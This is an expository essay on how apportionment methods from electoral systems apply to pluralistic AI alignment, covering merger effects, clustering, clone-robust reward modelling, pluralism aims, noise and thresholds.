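Political parties face this choice when they decide whether to merge or split before an election. *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) defines a method as encouraging coalitions if two parties that merge and keep all their voters never win fewer seats than they would separately, and as encouraging schisms if they never win more. D'Hondt is the only divisor method that encourages coalitions and respects lower quota, and Adams is the only one that encourages schisms and respects upper quota.

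The quota conditions rule out more extreme methods. In one example, a divisor method much harsher on small parties than D'Hondt gives two merging parties four extra seats out of 36, but leaves the three smallest parties below their lower quotas. By contrast, under largest remainder and all five historical divisor methods, a merger of two parties changes their combined total by at most one seat.

Janson calculates that when groups with shares p and q merge, a divisor method with rounding point r changes their combined total by an average of (r − 1/2)(1 − p − q). If B and C merged, they would on average gain 0.45 of a reply under D'Hondt, lose the same amount under Adams, and neither gain nor lose under Sainte-Laguë. Extending his calculation to a merger of all four small groups gives an average gain of 1.24 replies under D'Hondt. These averages don't depend on the number of other groups or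 their individual sizes.

Gains of half a seat can add up when a country runs D'Hondt separately in many districts. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) examines the 2023 Polish election, in which three opposition parties considered a joint list but ran separately, winning 157, 65 and 26 seats. Recalculating the result with their votes combined in every region showed that all three would have gained seats.

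Balinski and Young thought that rewarding mergers was an advantage of D'Hondt, because fewer and larger parties promote political stability. That reason doesn't apply well to answers, since a list of replies doesn't have to form a government. If the four small groups merge and get one reply under D'Hondt, someone still has to choose which answer it contains. Applying D'Hondt again within the merged group picks B, so the supporters of C, D and E gain only if they regard B's answer as a fair substitute for their own.

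All of this comes from rounding. Over 1,000 replies, every classical method gives the 176 people exactly 176 replies, however those people are grouped. A lottery with ex ante proportionality gives them an average of 1.76 replies in every column of the table.

### When software draws the groups

Political parties register themselves, but software often determines which answers count as one group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a widely cited proposal discussed below, suggests surveying people and clustering their answers by meaning. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts single opinions from online discussions, clusters them and checks which clusters a model's reply expresses.

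Clustering software usually has a setting that controls how fine the clusters are. In the running example, changing it could move the minority from no replies to three under Sainte-Laguë. A developer could try several settings and pick the one with the most convenient result without contradicting any vote. One safeguard is to ask people which answers they would accept. If most supporters of B would accept C instead, and most supporters of C would accept B, there is a good case for treating the two as one group. Approval ballots collect this information directly, which is why the compromise answer F could win a place in the running example without anyone merging the groups beforehand.

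Outsiders can exploit clustering as well. Under Adams, a campaign that worded its objection in nine sufficiently different ways could fill most of a list. Under Sainte-Laguë, it would do best with three versions. Balinski and Young mention a simple defence that Sweden used, a first divisor of 0.7 instead of 0.5, so that a party needs more votes for its first seat. With that change, the 176 people still get two replies as one group but none if split into three. But the defence also hurts honest small groups. B loses its only reply, and A gets all ten.

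### Copies of answers

Duplicates can also distort preference training, because a language model often writes the answers that raters compare, and some of them are nearly identical. In the earlier example about phones in schools, "lessons only" had the highest Borda count, 70% against 60% for a full ban. Suppose the data instead contain four wordings of "lessons only", and raters are evenly split between them. Each wording still wins 40% of its comparisons with the full ban and all of those with "no ban", but only half of those with the other three wordings, so its average falls to 58%. The full ban stays at 60% and now wins.

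Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) make this a formal requirement in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of an existing answer changes each answer's score by an amount that shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails this test, even when the data reflect the raters' preferences exactly.

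Their remedy weights each answer by the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Adding a near-copy of an answer splits that answer's weight between the two and barely changes the other weights. If the three phone policies have equal total weight, "lessons only" wins again, however many wordings it has.

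The researchers tested this on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average score at first, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weights, the scores hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

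The method also relies on raters giving similar scores to similar texts. "Ban phones in lessons" and "don't ban phones in lessons" differ by one word, and if a similarity measure placed them close together, the method would treat opposite views as copies. The method doesn't correct for fake accounts either. Fifty fake accounts that all prefer B would raise B's support from 47 to 97, and reweighting the answers wouldn't reveal them.

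### Adding up over people instead

Some rules avoid the grouping problem by summing over individuals. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that score items by fixed weights on their features, such as a food bank that ranks recipients by need and distance. People disagree about the weights, but the system must use one set. The paper's standard is that people who make up 30% of the population should agree with at least 30% of the pairwise comparisons in the resulting rankings.

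Averaging everyone's weights can leave a minority with no share of the outcome. If 70% of people want one set of weights and 30% want the exact opposite, the average ranks everything as the majority would, and the minority disagrees with every comparison. The *angular mean* instead treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's. When the two groups' directions are almost opposite, the angular mean lies 30% of the way round from the majority's to the minority's, so the majority agrees with about 70% of comparisons and the minority with about 30%.

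Dividing the minority into two groups with the same weights leaves this total unchanged, so the grouping doesn't affect the result, but it does affect the guarantee. If 1,000 people each want slightly different weights, each counts as a separate type and is guaranteed agreement on only 0.1% of comparisons. The proof assumes that the items' features are spread evenly in all directions. On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every rule met the standard easily. The angular mean clearly outperformed the ordinary average only after the researchers selected more divided subsets.

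### Three kinds of pluralism

Even after we decide which groups count, a proportional share isn't always the right aim. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names the three aims that the question about car-free streets illustrated. *Distributional pluralism* means matching a population's shares, *steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a given perspective, and *Overton pluralism* means covering every reasonable answer. The last is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

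The running example shows how much the choice of aim matters. The next table compares two cases, one where everyone reads all ten replies as a single list and one where each person sees one of the ten at random.

| Method | Ten replies (A, B, C, D, E) | Views included | People who find their view if everyone reads all ten | People who get their view if each sees one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
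| Winner-take-all, D'Hondt | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 5 | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Sainte-Laguë | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 5 | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Largest remainder | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 5 | 91.6% | 66.8% |
| Adams | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 51.2% |

The last two columns rank the methods in opposite orders. Using a lottery doesn't remove this conflict. A separate proportional draw for each person gives 68.7% of people their own view, while a shared list filled by Grimmett's coordinated lottery includes the views of 90.2% on average.

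**Personal answers.** When a reply serves only the person who asked, always answering A (winner-take-all) is better than a proportional draw. A system does better still if it can identify each user's preferred answer more than 82.4% of the time, and asking the user may be enough. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts such personalization as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a system can predict one user's preferences well without representing the disagreements in a population. Guessing from a user's group is also risky. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotypes, and a system that gave every young user the most common view among young people would be applying winner-take-all to smaller groups.

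If the aim is to show readers which views exist, the second to eighth copies of A add nothing. A list that gives each of the five answers once shows the same views as the Adams list in half the space. Apportionment is then unnecessary, unless the A items differ in some useful way. Stating how much support each answer has would keep readers from assuming that the five views are equally popular, though Sorensen and colleagues note that models struggle to do this well.

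Coverage has other drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that a common coverage score always rises when a reply adds another perspective, even though other groups may then approve of the reply less and the extra length makes it harder to read. A model can also pad its list with views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the fraction of the listed views that people support.

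Proportionality fits best when the number of outputs a group gets matters in itself. Simulated survey respondents are a clear case, because a survey with the wrong mix gives the wrong totals. A jury of reward models is another, because each model has a vote. Giving the four small groups four votes out of ten, as Adams's method does, would more than double their influence.

But proportional seats don't guarantee proportional results. If ten reward models vote on every reply by simple majority, and eight of them represent group A, then A wins every time and the other two never affect the outcome. To give the smaller groups their share of the replies, the system would have to pick one reward model at random to decide each reply, or use a rule such as Phragmén's that keeps track of who has already won.

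*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* compares several other aims, including utilitarian alignment, which seeks the highest average satisfaction. But that aim is hard to achieve from comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, no training method can always come close to the annotators' average reward.

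### Questions with a right answer

Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If 10% of people believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, a model shouldn't therefore give that answer in 10% of its replies. Doing so would be the false balance that journalists are criticized for when they present a settled question as open.

A developer can limit proportionality to questions with no established answer, but must then decide which questions those are. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

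Both definitions accept popularity as an alternative to evidence, which can let majority bias back in. If 80% counted as an overwhelming majority, A would be the correct answer in the running example and the other four would have no claim to a place, even if the question were one of pure taste. It seems safer to use evidence alone for factual claims and shares alone for preferences. Many questions mix the two. For example, a question about school phone bans can involve both evidence on whether bans improve exam results and preferences about how much those results matter compared with pupils' freedom. A model can state the evidence once and then give the different conclusions that people draw from it.

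Shares are also the right answer to factual questions about public opinion. If a user asks what people think about phone bans, the accurate reply is the survey result.

### Harmful preferences

A proportional model often gives a common opinion, even if the opinion is harmful. Sorensen and colleagues propose first limiting the model to reasonable answers, then matching the population's proportions among those answers.

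The filter has a side effect that their proposal doesn't discuss. Suppose a developer removes C from the running example as harmful and applies largest remainder to the remaining 955 people. A's quota rises from 8.24 to 8.63 and B's from 0.47 to 0.49. A then gets nine replies and B gets one, so C's place goes to the majority, even though D and E were next in line before the removal. Asking C's supporters for their second choice would avoid this. If they all named D, D would have 88 supporters and take the place.

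### Disagreement that is only error

Random mistakes can look like minority views, and the two are hardest to tell apart in small groups. Suppose all 1,000 people in the running example prefer A, but 17.6% of their responses are mistakes, spread evenly over the other four answers. Each of those answers would then get about 44 responses, give or take six or seven. The actual counts of 47, 45, 43 and 41 are all within that range.

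Asking everyone a second time would reveal the slips, because about 39 of the 47 people who chose B would then choose A. Without this check, a method that guarantees every group an output may give 40% of the list to mistakes. Assuming that small groups are noise is the opposite error and at least as serious, because a developer who assumes this will never find out if it is wrong.

### Shares of which population?

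If the raters are unrepresentative, even an exactly proportional method reproduces the wrong shares. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models trained on contractors' pooled judgments.

Better sampling can fix this only when there is a definite population to sample. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that for many open-ended questions there are no data on shares. Pooling everyone is not a neutral solution. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one group but 20% of the other prefer the first of two answers. A model that gives each group the other's shares has a total variation distance of zero from the pooled 50/50 split, but 0.6 from each group's actual split.

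Even a good sample gives imprecise estimates of small groups' shares. If the 1,000 people are a random sample of a large population, E's true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 5%, and B's lead of six people over E could easily be due to chance. Sainte-Laguë still gives B a reply and E none, whereas a lottery would give them similar chances of getting one.

### Thresholds and guaranteed seats

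Legislatures often depart from proportionality on purpose, in both directions. Germany generally requires a party to win 5% of the national vote to receive a proportional share of seats. The main reason is to avoid a parliament too fragmented to support a stable government. In the running example, a 5% threshold excludes B, C, D and E, so A takes all ten replies under every method, including Adams. If B, C, D and E are counted as one group, they have 17.6% and pass easily. With a threshold, the grouping therefore matters more than the choice of apportionment method.

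Germany's reason for its 5% threshold doesn't apply to a list of answers, but a threshold can still exclude mistaken answers, fake accounts and views that hardly anyone holds. A developer could base that threshold on the measured error rate instead of choosing a round number. Whether people choose the same answer when asked again is a better test than whether it has 5% support.

By contrast, the European Parliament gives smaller countries more than a proportional share of seats. The European Union's treaties give every member country at least six seats and at most 96, and require larger countries to have more people per seat. Malta has roughly ten times as many seats per resident as Germany. In 2011 a group of mathematicians that included Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a formula for allocating the seats, known as the Cambridge Compromise. It gives each country five seats and divides the rest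 in proportion to population, rounding up as Adams's method does and capping each country at 96.

Guaranteed seats make sense in the European Parliament because its members are countries, and each has an interest in being heard however few people live in it. Malta also can't split into nine countries to get 54 seats instead of 6. A cluster of similar answers, however, can split whenever somebody rewords the answers or changes a setting. A developer who wants to guarantee small groups a minimum has a stronger case with groups that exist independently of the system, such as language communities or the age bands in a census.
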